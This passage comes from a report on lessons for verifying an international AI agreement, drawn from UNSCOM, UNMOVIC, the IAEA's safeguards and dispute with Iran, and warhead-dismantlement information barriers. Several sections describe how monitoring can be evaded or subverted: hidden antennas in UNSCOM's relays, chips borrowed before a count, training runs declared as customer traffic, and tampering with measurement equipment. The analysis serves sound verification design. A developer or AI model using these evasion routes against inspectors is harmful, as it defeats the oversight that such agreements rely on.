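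UNSCOM told its inspectors not to take instructions from any government. Tucker, a former inspector, thought national interests still influenced many of his colleagues, if only unconsciously. The commission also relied on governments for intelligence about where to look. The United States lent it a U-2 spy plane, and before each flight UNSCOM told Washington which places it wanted photographed.

### What UNSCOM found

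The borrowed experts were good at the job. Iraq declared that only ten scientists had worked on biological weapons, all of them on defensive research. The inspectors noticed that there seemed to be no managers between the top officials and the technical staff, and eventually established that more than 150 scientists and senior technicians had taken part.

At Al Hakam, a desert factory that Iraq said made pesticide and animal feed, inspectors examined a spray drier. It produced particles too small to settle on crops but the right size to float in the air and reach deep into the lungs. Documents later confirmed that Iraq had intended the factory for biological weapons, and UNSCOM blew it up in June 1996.

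By March 1998 the commission had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, 38,537 filled and empty chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical agent, according to the United Nations' *UNSCOM Main Achievements* (1998). The Federation of American Scientists reports that the commission had also accounted for all but two of the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported from the Soviet Union.

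Iraq's own conduct made the remaining questions hard to settle. In March 1992 it admitted that it had held back some banned weapons, but claimed to have secretly destroyed them the previous summer, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2008). Inspectors had to judge from fragments, records and interviews whether it had destroyed everything. It would be similarly difficult to confirm that a company had deleted a forbidden AI model it had trained in secret.

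A UN panel under the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim concluded in March 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programs has been eliminated", but that critical gaps remained on biological weapons. Springer notes in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they were partly judging their own work.

### Two eavesdropping operations

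Iraq often moved banned material before the inspectors arrived. The security units that hid it also guarded President Saddam Hussein, and used the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, let inspectors carry radio scanners to intercept these units' messages. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings. Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?* reproduces a Washington Post story of 8 January 1999 in which American and UN officials described the operation. Ekéus said he had warned members of the Security Council in early 1997 that the operation might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam.

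In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automated equipment that sent the intercepts to its National Security Agency. American officials said this spared inspectors the risk of being caught with scanners. Washington allowed only Ekéus's successor, the Australian Richard Butler, and Butler's American deputy, Charles Duelfer, to see the results, and sent them partial transcripts. Washington said it passed on everything relevant to UNSCOM's work, but the commission could not check this.

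Scott Ritter, the American inspector who had proposed the scanners, resigned that August. He complained that the United States had never briefed the UN operation on the new intercepts (Lynch 1999, *US Used UN to Spy on Iraq, Aides Say*). American officials replied that they had cut off only Ritter.

After press reports in January 1999, American officials admitted keeping some of the intelligence for their own use. They said it was a by-product of helping UNSCOM and had been of little value against Saddam's government. "The whole purpose of UNSCOM was to spy on Iraq," a White House aide protested in TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999). Butler denied that the commission had spied for anybody or handed the operation to the Americans.

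The aide had a point, since inspectors have to uncover what the host is hiding. But UNSCOM's mandate covered weapons, and the same intercepts could help a government that wanted to overthrow Saddam. Lynch reports that American and British air strikes in December 1998 hit organizations the inspectors had been investigating, though it was unclear whether Washington had used the intercepts to choose targets. An AI inspectorate's records of training runs could also be used for purposes other than verification, even if nobody acted in bad faith.

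The second operation was worse for UNSCOM because, by most accounts, its chairmen knew nothing about it. In March 1996 the commission began sending pictures from its monitoring cameras to Baghdad by radio, through relay stations built by American technicians on loan to UNSCOM. Gellman (1999) reported in the Washington Post that the technicians were intelligence operatives who had hidden antennas in the relays to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons. The CIA told Duelfer, according to Gellman's sources, but Washington decided not to tell Ekéus or Butler.

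This account relies on documents and anonymous officials. Ekéus doubted it, because Iraqi technicians had regularly taken the stations apart and should have found the antennas. The State Department would neither confirm nor deny it. Some American officials told Gellman they had considered the risk of discrediting international arms control, but thought discovery unlikely. By May 1997, according to his sources, an Iranian agent in Baghdad had noticed suspicious transmissions, and Britain had intercepted the agent's message and asked the Americans for an explanation.

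UNSCOM's legal rights could not protect it from this kind of misuse, because the problem was in equipment UNSCOM had installed itself. The American team in Iraq returned several times for "maintenance", so auditors looking for backdoors in AI monitoring devices would have to check the devices again after every repair.

### How UNSCOM lost its standing

The inspections had ended before the disclosures. Iraq banned them in August 1998, and the remaining staff left just before the December air strikes. But the disclosures made it harder to send UNSCOM back. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported that Iraq claimed vindication. RFE/RL reported that Russia and China had been calling for Butler's replacement since the air strikes, and that France wanted a system that did not rely on officials lent by governments. Russia later called for UNSCOM's abolition. On 4 February Butler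 announced that he would not seek another term.

Some of this opposition had other causes. The Arms Control Association's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* explains that Russia, China and France already wanted to lift the economic sanctions on Iraq and rely on monitoring, while the United States and Britain wanted full disarmament first. The spying reports gave Russia, China and France a stronger argument against the existing inspectorate. The reports did not show that any of UNSCOM's findings about Iraq's weapons were false, so a government could believe those findings and still refuse to admit the inspectors.

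### UNMOVIC's new rules

In December 1999 the Security Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, France and Russia abstained, according to the British Iraq Inquiry's *Executive Summary*. They also objected to a nominee for chairman before the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix got the post. France's ambassador said that a new body meant "a new person in charge", the Acronym Institute reports.

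Blix's organizational plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000) kept inspections without notice but changed who carried them out. The UN would employ and pay most staff, recruit them from as many countries as possible, and forbid them to take instructions from any government. Experts paid by their governments could work for UNMOVIC only in special circumstances and with the chairman's approval. Iraqi oil sales funded UNMOVIC. The IAEA already had its own long-term international staff.

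Governments could still give UNMOVIC intelligence, but UNMOVIC could not give them any in return. Only Blix and one office under him could receive the intelligence, and the official in charge of that office had to assess it critically and share sensitive material only with people Blix named. The plan did let the inspectors ask governments for clarification and tell them what information would be useful.

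The one-way rule addressed the sharing of intercepts, but it could not by itself have stopped the hidden antennas, since UNSCOM had not knowingly shared what they collected. UN employment made it harder for a government to place its agents among the technicians, though an employee could still secretly work for a government. The one-way rule also left governments free to choose which tips to send, so they could still influence where the inspectors looked. Inspectors would also reveal their interest in a factory if they asked a government for more information about it.

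Independence also meant losing experienced staff. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, and those still on government contracts had to compete for jobs at UNMOVIC. The new body therefore ran its own training, including lessons on local sensitivities and handling confrontations. *UN Security Council Approves UNMOVIC Plan* (Rice, 2000) reports that Russia's ambassador, Sergey Lavrov, said his country's acceptance of UNMOVIC's work would depend on the details. Iraq still refused to let inspectors return.

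### Less than four months in Iraq

Iraq readmitted inspectors on 27 November 2002, while the United States was threatening to invade. By 17 March 2003 UNMOVIC had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had never been inspected before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA carried out another 237 and found no evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. Blix (2003), in *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*, told the Security Council on 7 March that his inspectors were getting into sites with far less difficulty than UNSCOM had. He thought outside pressure might be the reason, so the easier access does not prove that the new staffing rules had won Iraq's trust.

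UNMOVIC reported findings unwelcome to both Iraq and the United States. Iraq insisted that its Al Samoud 2 missiles were within the permitted range, but an international panel calculated that they exceeded it, and Iraq began destroying them. The inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 before they left. American and other intelligence agencies had claimed that Iraq was producing biological weapons in mobile units and hiding banned work underground. The inspectors checked suspect vehicles and used ground-penetrating radar, and Blix said they had so far found no evidence of either.

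Blix did not say that Iraq was free of banned weapons. Old questions about anthrax and the nerve agent VX remained open. Inspectors had asked 54 scientists for private interviews, and only 14 had given them by the end. Blix said that resolving the main questions would take months, even if Iraq cooperated actively. Extra inspectors mattered less to him than better information about where to look. UNMOVIC withdrew on 18 March, and the American-led invasion began the next day. Searches after the invasion found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons.

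A member government used UNSCOM for spying, and the redesign tried to prevent that from happening again. In 2003 the inspectors did what the new rules intended, but the United States went to war before they had finished, which better staffing rules could not have prevented.

The earlier arithmetic helps show what a few more months of inspections might have been worth. Suppose an American official was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had banned weapons. Suppose he also thought that by March the inspectors had a 40 per cent chance of finding such weapons if they existed, and a 5 per cent chance of making a false accusation if they did not. If the inspectors had found nothing by then, he should still have been 85 per cent sure. If a few more months had raised the chance of detection to 95 per cent and the inspectors had still found nothing, he should have been only 32 per cent sure. These figures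 are invented, and UNMOVIC's actual report was more mixed than a finding of nothing. But they show how an official could reasonably doubt an unfinished inspection and still have good reason to let it finish.

The Security Council had also left room for argument about what Iraq had to do. Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, required Iraq to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively". Blix told the council that Iraq's recent efforts could be called active but not immediate, so governments could cite the delay to argue for war or the progress to argue for more inspections. An AI agreement would leave less room for such disputes if it stated how long an investigation may take, what counts as cooperation, and what each government may do before the inspectors finish.

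## The International Atomic Energy Agency: routine inspection and its breakdown in Iran

The IAEA mostly works in countries that nobody has accused of cheating, unlike the UN's special inspectors in Iraq, who dealt with one defeated country that had already cheated. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and drew conclusions about 175 states, according to IAEA (2025). People who call for an "IAEA for AI" usually have this routine work in mind.

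The agency's inspections are based on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. Under it, states without nuclear weapons promise never to acquire them and accept inspections, called safeguards, of all their peaceful nuclear material. The treaty does not require this of the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, which include the United States and China.

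### Counting material against an agreed number

Most countries' safeguards agreements follow a model that the IAEA's board approved in 1971. Its stated aim is "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use for a weapon or an unknown purpose.

A state first declares all its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration. It then keeps accounts for each plant or part of a plant. From time to time the operator takes stock, and the accounts yield a simple sum:

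material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a plant starts with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg, it should have 220 kg left. If inspectors find 218 kg, 2 kg is unaccounted for. That doesn't necessarily mean someone stole it, since instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in pipes, so the agency has to state the margin of error along with the result. In a plant that handles 800 kg a year, a 1 per cent measurement error comes to 8 kg.

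Inspectors also take their own measurements. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record movements, so inspectors do not have to remeasure everything. The IAEA's safeguards glossary lists ways to cheat, such as falsifying records, substituting dummy fuel, and borrowing material from another plant for the length of an inspection. The owner of several data centres could borrow AI chips in the same way before a count.

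The glossary also defines the "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. It is 8 kg for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235, the type of uranium atom that weapons need. A second table gives estimates of how long a state would take to turn each material into bomb parts, such as seven to ten days for plutonium metal and one to three months for plutonium in spent reactor fuel. Inspectors therefore have to check the metal more often.

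The number also determines how much work an inspection takes. Suppose a store holds 100 drums and a cheat would have to empty ten of them to get 8 kg of plutonium. An inspector who opens seven drums at random has a 53 per cent chance of finding an empty one. If the goal were to detect the loss of 4 kg, the cheat would have to empty only five drums, and the inspector would have to open 13 for about the same chance.

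Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium. He writes that adopting that figure would require the IAEA to inspect about twice as often, which makes any change a political fight over money. Other critics want a much larger cut. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to divide the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium by about eight. If these critics are right, a state could divert enough material for a bomb even if inspectors met their goal.

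Even so, the number defines a question inspectors can answer, which is whether 8 kg of plutonium has gone missing within a certain time. They can calculate their chance of noticing such a loss, and they do not have to decide whether a government wants a bomb.

Governments have not agreed on such a number for AI. They could choose a cap on training runs, such as the 10^26 operations in the earlier example, but it would become outdated faster. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics, whereas developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing.

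Accounting would also fail for the models themselves because copying a model's weights, unlike stealing plutonium, leaves nothing missing. Chips are more like plutonium, and an inspector could compare the hours each chip was available with the hours its owner declared. That would reveal undeclared use, but not a training run declared as customer traffic.

The IAEA has a related difficulty with material that a state never declared. The Additional Protocol, which the agency's board approved in 1997 to supplement its safeguards agreements, gives inspectors more information and access to more places. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (IAEA, 2020) concluded that "all nuclear material" remained in peaceful activities in only 69 of the 131 states that had both a safeguards agreement and the protocol in force. For the other 62, and for 44 states without the protocol, the agency vouched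 only for declared material.

### Rules that make inspectors tolerable

Under the IAEA's rules for inspectors, a state can refuse individual inspectors and has 30 days to reply when the agency proposes one. It can also object to an inspector it has already accepted. The agency must then propose someone else, but if repeated refusals hinder inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the agency's Board of Governors.

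This lets a government exclude a suspected spy without shutting out the whole agency, but it also lets a government exclude inspectors because they are skilled. In January 2007 Iran asked for the removal of certain inspectors, and the IAEA (2007) replied that enough remained for it to do its work. An AI inspectorate facing such requests might soon run short of inspectors, because far fewer people could recognize a disguised training run.

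The model agreement also limits what inspectors may learn and repeat. They may ask only for the minimum information they need. If a plant's design is especially sensitive, they can study the documents on the state's premises and leave them there. The agency may share what it learns only with its own staff and the Board, and only as far as their duties require. The Board consists of 35 governments, so other states can still receive some of this information.

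The IAEA pays for its inspections with money from its member states, and the inspected state pays its own costs of complying, so an inspected government is not the inspectors' client. But the agency depends on its members to fund it adequately, and it has complained that money for safeguards has not kept pace with demand.

The inspectors report their findings, and the Board decides what they mean. Under the model agreement, the Board may report a state to the UN Security Council without proof of diversion if the agency is "not able to verify" that none has taken place. The Board must first give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. A state cannot take this finding to arbitration, though it can take most other disputes there.

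The rule discourages obstruction, because a state cannot escape judgment by keeping inspectors out. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, since a secret training run may leave nothing for inspectors to find later. It would also need to specify what happens when a state has an honest reason for keeping them out.

### What the United States and China accept

Neither the United States nor China is subject to these rules. Each has instead signed a "voluntary offer" agreement, under which it lists some civilian facilities and the agency chooses which of them to inspect.

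The American agreement excludes any facility "associated with activities with direct national security significance to the United States". The agreement is meant to show other countries that safeguards will not put their nuclear industries at an economic disadvantage, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*. More than 250 civilian nuclear sites licensed by the commission have been on the list since the agreement took effect.

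The agency has inspected 12 of those sites since 1980. As of December 2020, it had selected none for inspection since 2010, though four were sending it their accounts, according to the NRC's *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*. These figures exclude Department of Energy sites. The agency gives the US government inspectors' names before each visit, and commission staff accompany them.

China was the last of the five to make an offer. In 1985 its delegate told the agency's annual conference that China would open "some of its civilian nuclear installations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*. The agreement took effect in September 1989, and China added a protocol in 2002.

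The agency's conclusion about the five nuclear-weapon states is correspondingly narrow. For 2024 it said that material in the selected facilities had stayed in peaceful activities or that the states had withdrawn it "as provided for in the agreements", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The United States and China can therefore support the IAEA without opening any site that matters to their national security. Frontier AI laboratories would be such sites, so an AI agreement that excluded sites of this kind would leave inspectors with little to inspect.

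There is also a practical reason for the small number of inspections. The five already have nuclear weapons, so inspectors who accounted for all their civilian uranium would learn little about the danger they pose. By contrast, the United States and China would be the two parties most in need of inspection under an AI agreement between them.

### Iran, 2025 and 2026

As a non-nuclear-weapon state under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, Iran must accept full inspections by the agency. For years the agency tried to find out why there were traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. The agency's Board asked for a complete assessment, which Director General Rafael Grossi delivered in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance. The Board based this finding on Iran's failure to explain the traces, according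 to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*.

Israel began bombing Iran the next day. The United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the attacks ended on the 24th. Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant in Isfahan on 13 June, the day after Iran declared it, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but they have never seen it.

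The agency stopped its inspections for safety reasons, and Iran agreed. Iran's parliament then passed a law allowing cooperation only with the consent of the Supreme National Security Council (Baghishov, *Iranian MFA paints status of contacts with IAEA*, 2026). Iran cited its safety concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

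In September 2025 Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume inspections at all declared sites. Two months later the agency was still reminding Iran that it owed a report on the bombed sites, according to the IAEA (2026). By late February 2026 inspectors had visited some other sites but not the main ones that had been attacked, according to an AFP report in GZH, *AIEA pede que Irã coopere de forma 'construtiva' na verificação de instalações* (2026).

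A second war broke out on 28 February, and nuclear facilities were again among the targets. Since then inspectors have worked only at the Bushehr power station. In a June report the agency told Iran that safeguards "cannot be suspended by Iran under any circumstances", according to Dawn's *IAEA report calls on Iran to fully cooperate, let inspections resume* (2026).

On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed the resolution. Twenty-three countries supported it, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. The remaining member did not vote because it had not met its financial obligations, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*. China and Russia can veto any action by the council, and action is unlikely, according to Arms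 Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

In a report on 13 November, the agency said it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". The agency also proposed a gradual return of inspectors, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Iran, Russia and China answered that full inspections could resume only after attacks and threats had ended and Iran had credible guarantees against new ones, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*. Iran was still a party to the NPT.

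With Iran holding to these conditions, the agency could work at only one power station at the start of December 2026. It did not know the exact location of the Isfahan plant, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can't resume inspections until US military threat removed*. Its estimate of Iran's most dangerous stock, 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, dated from 13 June 2025. That stock would contain up to 265 kg of uranium-235, which is more than ten significant quantities. The agency estimates that a state with working facilities could turn pure compounds of such uranium into bomb parts in one to three weeks. The strikes may have destroyed some of the facilities Iran would need, but nobody outside Iran had checked the whole stock for almost 18 months.

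### Which of Iran's charges does the evidence support?

The 2025 finding of non-compliance came before the American and Israeli attacks and concerned older events, so the attacks can't have caused it. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, nevertheless said in September that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from them. The attacks do partly explain the dispute since then. Iran's ambassador to the agency says that safe access to the bombed sites is "materially impossible", and inspectors could hardly have entered a collapsed enrichment hall that summer. But the damage does not explain why Iran will not say where the Isfahan plant is.

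Baghaei has also said that the agency, its Board and Grossi ignored the strikes on inspected sites (Report, *Iran expects no change in cooperation with IAEA*, 2026). Grossi reported the attacks to the Board and the Security Council on the day they began, and repeated that nobody should ever attack nuclear facilities, "regardless of the context or circumstances" (IAEA, 2025). The November 2026 report also acknowledged that the attacks had created an unprecedented situation. Iran has a better case if it means that Grossi objected only to such attacks in general, when it wanted him to condemn Israel and the United States.

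Iran's mission in Vienna went further and called the agency's reporting "unprofessional, unobjective, semi-technical, and politically influenced", as quoted in Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). To support that charge, Iran would need to identify wrong measurements or findings that the inspectors treated differently elsewhere. Its public statements in the autumn of 2026 mostly concerned the strikes and the Board.

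The charge fits the Board better. The United States helped bring the June 2025 resolution against Iran and bombed Iran ten days later. The investigation had gone on for years, so the timing does not show that the Board acted to justify the war. Still, an Iranian official had good reason to doubt that the United States was voting impartially. China and Russia, like the four sponsors, voted with their friends. They said the September 2026 decision lacked a legal basis, although the model agreement plainly lets the Board report a state when the agency cannot verify its nuclear material.

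Iran's complaints about leaked information cover both leaks to the press and alleged disclosures to Israel. AFP saw the confidential IAEA report from February 2026, and the Associated Press obtained the one from November. The agency sends these reports to its member governments, so the leaks may not have come from inspectors. Iranian media have also accused the agency of giving Israel confidential information, including scientists' names. That would be a far worse breach, but no independent body has publicly confirmed it, and the press leaks are not evidence of it.

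The United States may not have needed a leak to learn what inspectors found in Iran, because it sits on the agency's Board and was entitled to read the agency's reports, including how much enriched uranium Iran had. American intelligence knew about the main plants anyway, but the confidentiality rules did not keep the agency's findings from a government that later bombed the inspected sites.

The strikes also made Iran's refusal harder to interpret. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Iran has diverted uranium, and a 90 per cent chance that it would refuse access if it had. In peacetime, a state that had diverted nothing might refuse only 5 per cent of the time, so a refusal should raise the government's 20 per cent estimate to 82 per cent. After two rounds of bombing, such a state might refuse 60 per cent of the time for fear that inspectors' reports would help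 the next attack, so a refusal should raise the estimate only to 27 per cent. The figures are invented, but they show why the Board's members could reasonably disagree about what Iran was hiding, even setting aside their alliances.

### How the agency does on the five tests

The agency's inspectors are more independent than its Board because they work for an international organization under common procedures, while the Board's members vote as governments. An AI inspectorate could likewise have inspectors find the facts and a separate body judge them, but the judgments would still be political if the United States and China helped to judge each other.

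The IAEA is most competent where a state has declared its material and inspectors can measure it. It can also detect signs of undeclared work, as it did when it found uranium traces in Iran, but it then spent years trying to get an explanation. Because the IAEA publishes its goals, outsiders can calculate what it might miss, as critics of the significant quantity have done.

Giving inspectors access while protecting secrets works well at civilian nuclear plants, where inspectors mostly need to know the weight and composition of the material. In a warhead, even those facts can be secret, so different methods are needed. Safeguards agreements avoid this problem by excluding military work. The model agreement even lets a state withdraw material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as fuelling a submarine, without telling the agency anything classified about that use. An AI company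 that served both civilian customers and the armed forces could use a similar exemption to keep much of its computing out of inspection.

Nearly every country has accepted the agency's authority in some form, which gives it more legitimacy than the Korean commission had. But countries without nuclear weapons accept far more inspection than the five recognized nuclear powers, and Iran can cite this unequal treatment. China defends the agency's technical role but rejects its Board's verdict on Iran, so even if China supported an AI inspectorate, it might not accept the inspectorate's judgments.

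The agency lost its access when war broke out, although its agreement with Iran remains in force and the two still correspond. No rule about staffing or confidentiality could have reassured Iran that its inspected sites would not be bombed again. The United States and China could at least promise not to attack or sabotage each other's declared data centres, and agree in advance how inspectors would return if one were attacked or sabotaged. They would also have to decide who can read the inspectors' reports, because a list of a rival's most important data centres would help a saboteur.

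## Nuclear warheads: measuring an object the inspector may not see

From 1996 to 2002 the IAEA worked with the United States and Russia on how to inspect plutonium from nuclear weapons, which its ordinary safeguards exclude. Both countries were dismantling Cold War warheads, and in 2000 each agreed to dispose of 34 tonnes of weapons plutonium. The project, called the Trilateral Initiative, was meant to let the agency confirm that such material had left the weapons programmes for good. A state can withdraw material it submits under a voluntary offer. Thomas Shea, who ran the agency's office for the project, explains in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that under the initiative a state could choose what to submit but would not be able to withdraw it later.

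The plutonium parts of a warhead have a secret shape, mass and composition. The two countries could have removed the secrets by melting and blending the metal before inspection, but that might have delayed inspections for decades. They could not give the agency the secret details because the NPT forbids them to help other states acquire nuclear weapons. An AI developer would be just as reluctant to give inspectors its model weights.

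The experts considered having inspectors identify each object as a particular model of warhead, or begin inspections when a warhead came off its missile. Shea writes in *The Trilateral Initiative*, a later account, that identifying warheads raised far greater security concerns. The experts settled for confirming that a container held weapons plutonium, without proving that the plutonium came from a warhead. The agency could then have vouched for the plutonium taken out of military use, but not for the number of warheads destroyed.

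### What the inspectors would learn

The experts reviewed every measurement the agency already used and concluded that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. So they agreed that a machine would measure the object and show only whether it had certain properties, called attributes.

An object passed only if its container held plutonium, the plutonium was of the kind used in weapons, and the plutonium's mass exceeded an agreed threshold. The second condition depended on the mix of two types of plutonium atom. Weapons plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, so the object had to contain less than one tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239.

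The experts had not set the mass threshold by late 2001, and expected it to differ between stores. If each warhead part weighed 4 kg and the threshold was 2 kg, the host could remove almost 2 kg from every part and still pass. After five parts, it would have kept more than the 8 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity. A higher threshold would let the host remove less, but would also reveal more to inspectors about the true mass.

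### Inside the information barrier

An information barrier is equipment that measures the secret object and releases only the agreed answer. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the design that American, Russian and IAEA experts provisionally agreed on.

The host puts the closed container into a shielded chamber with two kinds of detector. One records the energies of the gamma rays from the plutonium. Each type of plutonium atom emits its own pattern of energies, so this measurement gives the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The other detector counts neutrons that arrive in bursts, which come mainly from plutonium-240 atoms splitting on their own. The machine needs both results to calculate the mass. If the neutrons indicated 0.12 kg of plutonium-240 and the gamma rays a ratio of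 0.06, the object would contain 2 kg of plutonium-239, or 2.12 kg of plutonium in all.

Shielded cables carry the signals to computers in a shielded cabinet. The computers calculate the attributes and compare them with the thresholds, and a one-way connection passes only a yes or no to the display outside, such as a green or red light. The operator can only press a few switches. The computers have no hard drives, their software is on read-only chips, and the secret readings stay in memory that empties when the power goes off. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cuts the power.

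### A machine that neither side trusts

Both the inspector and the host have to trust the machine behind the green light completely. According to *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017), a compromised barrier could leak secrets to the inspectors or clear fake warheads. The host therefore checks that the equipment is safe near a weapon and does not store or transmit anything secret (certification). The inspector checks that the equipment is genuine and its answers are true (authentication).

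Each check can undermine the other. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) warns that certification may give the host access to the equipment without the inspector present, and so an excellent chance to tamper with it. Under the Trilateral Initiative, the host country would also have made the equipment. Shea called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task".

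If both sides design the machine together, they know what it should contain, but they still have to confirm that the machine in front of them matches the drawings. That is easier if the machine has few parts. Modern chips have millions of components too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine that instead uses about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray, test or cut open.

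Cutting a part open destroys it, so the two sides need spare machines and a random choice between them. In one version, the inspector supplies n identical units and the host takes all but two apart. Kowitt and colleagues put the chance that a malicious substitution goes undetected at

p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

With ten units that is about 2 per cent. But the formula gives the chance that two particular units both survive, so it applies to a cheat who has to rig both. A spy might need to rig only one, and a single rigged unit among ten would escape destruction one time in five. The Trilateral experts preferred to have the host build several systems. The agency would take some away to examine and seal the rest.

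Inspectors can also test the machine on objects whose contents they know. The agency was to receive plutonium samples made to pass or fail the test for each attribute. The machine would run these tests in an open mode that displayed the raw readings, and switch to a secure mode for secret objects. The measuring equipment would have no connection that revealed which mode was in use, so it would be hard to rig a detector to work correctly only during tests. But the samples could not closely resemble real warhead parts, because the properties of those parts were secret.

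Two American prototypes, demonstrated in 1999 and 2000, also had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the diagnostic information. Langner and colleagues suggested letting only the host read error codes, through another one-way connection. That might speed up repairs, but the inspector would have to trust the host's account of what had gone wrong.

All these checks lose their value if someone can alter the machine afterwards. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries on their joint research, concludes that the equipment's security matters while inspectors set it up, use it and take it away. Proving that nobody has touched the equipment since the last check takes a lot of time.

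### Britain and Norway rehearse an inspection

In 2007 Britain, a nuclear power, and Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, began studying how a country like Norway could help verify the dismantling of a warhead without learning how to build one. They invented a nuclear power, Torland, and a country without nuclear weapons, Luvania, whose inspectors would watch Torland dismantle a bomb.

In the first exercises, held in Norway in 2008 and 2009, Britain and Norway reversed their real positions. Norwegians played the hosts and British experts played the inspectors, with radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium. The inspectors tracked a mock bomb through the building with seals, cameras and radiation checks at the doors, though they could not watch the most sensitive work. They used a jointly designed information barrier four times, and it gave the correct result each time. They reported high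 confidence that the objects declared as the bomb and its parts had gone through the whole process.

They were less sure that the object had been a real bomb. Experts call this the initialization problem, and it is hard to solve later in the process because even perfect records don't help if the object was fake from the start. The Norwegian hosts also struggled to control the inspectors. They had too few escorts, so inspectors were sometimes alone with the containers, and because of a misunderstanding the inspectors took measurements that the hosts were supposed to take. The hosts did not try to cheat, so the exercise could not show whether the inspectors would have caught cheating.

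In December 2010 the British played the hosts, at their own Atomic Weapons Establishment, and the Norwegians the inspectors. This visit went much worse. The hosts withheld the building's design plans and described its purpose ambiguously. The inspectors could not identify possible routes for removing material, and left without understanding how the building fitted into the dismantling process. The hosts would not explain how the containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether a seal or a radiation detector would work on them. Fire and explosives rules cut their time further.

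Part of the difference came from the hosts' instructions, which in 2010 were to put security first and to respond to requests rather than offer help. A real nuclear power would probably give its staff similar instructions. Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the two sides should agree on detailed procedures before a visit, because a cautious host will otherwise impose more restrictions.

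The two countries later ran exercises for students with King's College London, whose researchers distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's motives, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. An inspector who spends weeks with friendly hosts may mistake trust for confidence.

They also improved their information barrier. In 2012 they tested it at Dounreay in Scotland on real plutonium, in samples of a few hundred grams, and then corrected its calculations. They wrote its software in two programming languages to see which version was easier to authenticate. But by 2015 it still measured only the ratio of the two plutonium types, and they described it as a research tool that would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

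### A barrier without a computer

Kowitt and colleagues removed the software altogether in 2026. Their method compares a suspect object with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspectors picked it at random from deployed weapons. It does not need agreed thresholds for mass or composition.

A generator fires pulses of neutrons through the object at a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons arrive later, so arrival time indicates energy. Uranium-235, which weapons use, absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies. The circuit counts neutrons in two time windows and blocks everything else. In the first window, 54 to 58 microseconds after the pulse, uranium-235 should have removed many of the neutrons, and in the second it should have removed few. A row of small lights shows the counts, and the inspector divides the first count rate by the second. More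 uranium-235 gives a lower ratio.

Even this ratio could reveal something about the object. The host therefore adds a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness to the beam and uses the same foil for both objects. The inspector can tell whether the ratios match, but not how much of the absorption came from the weapon.
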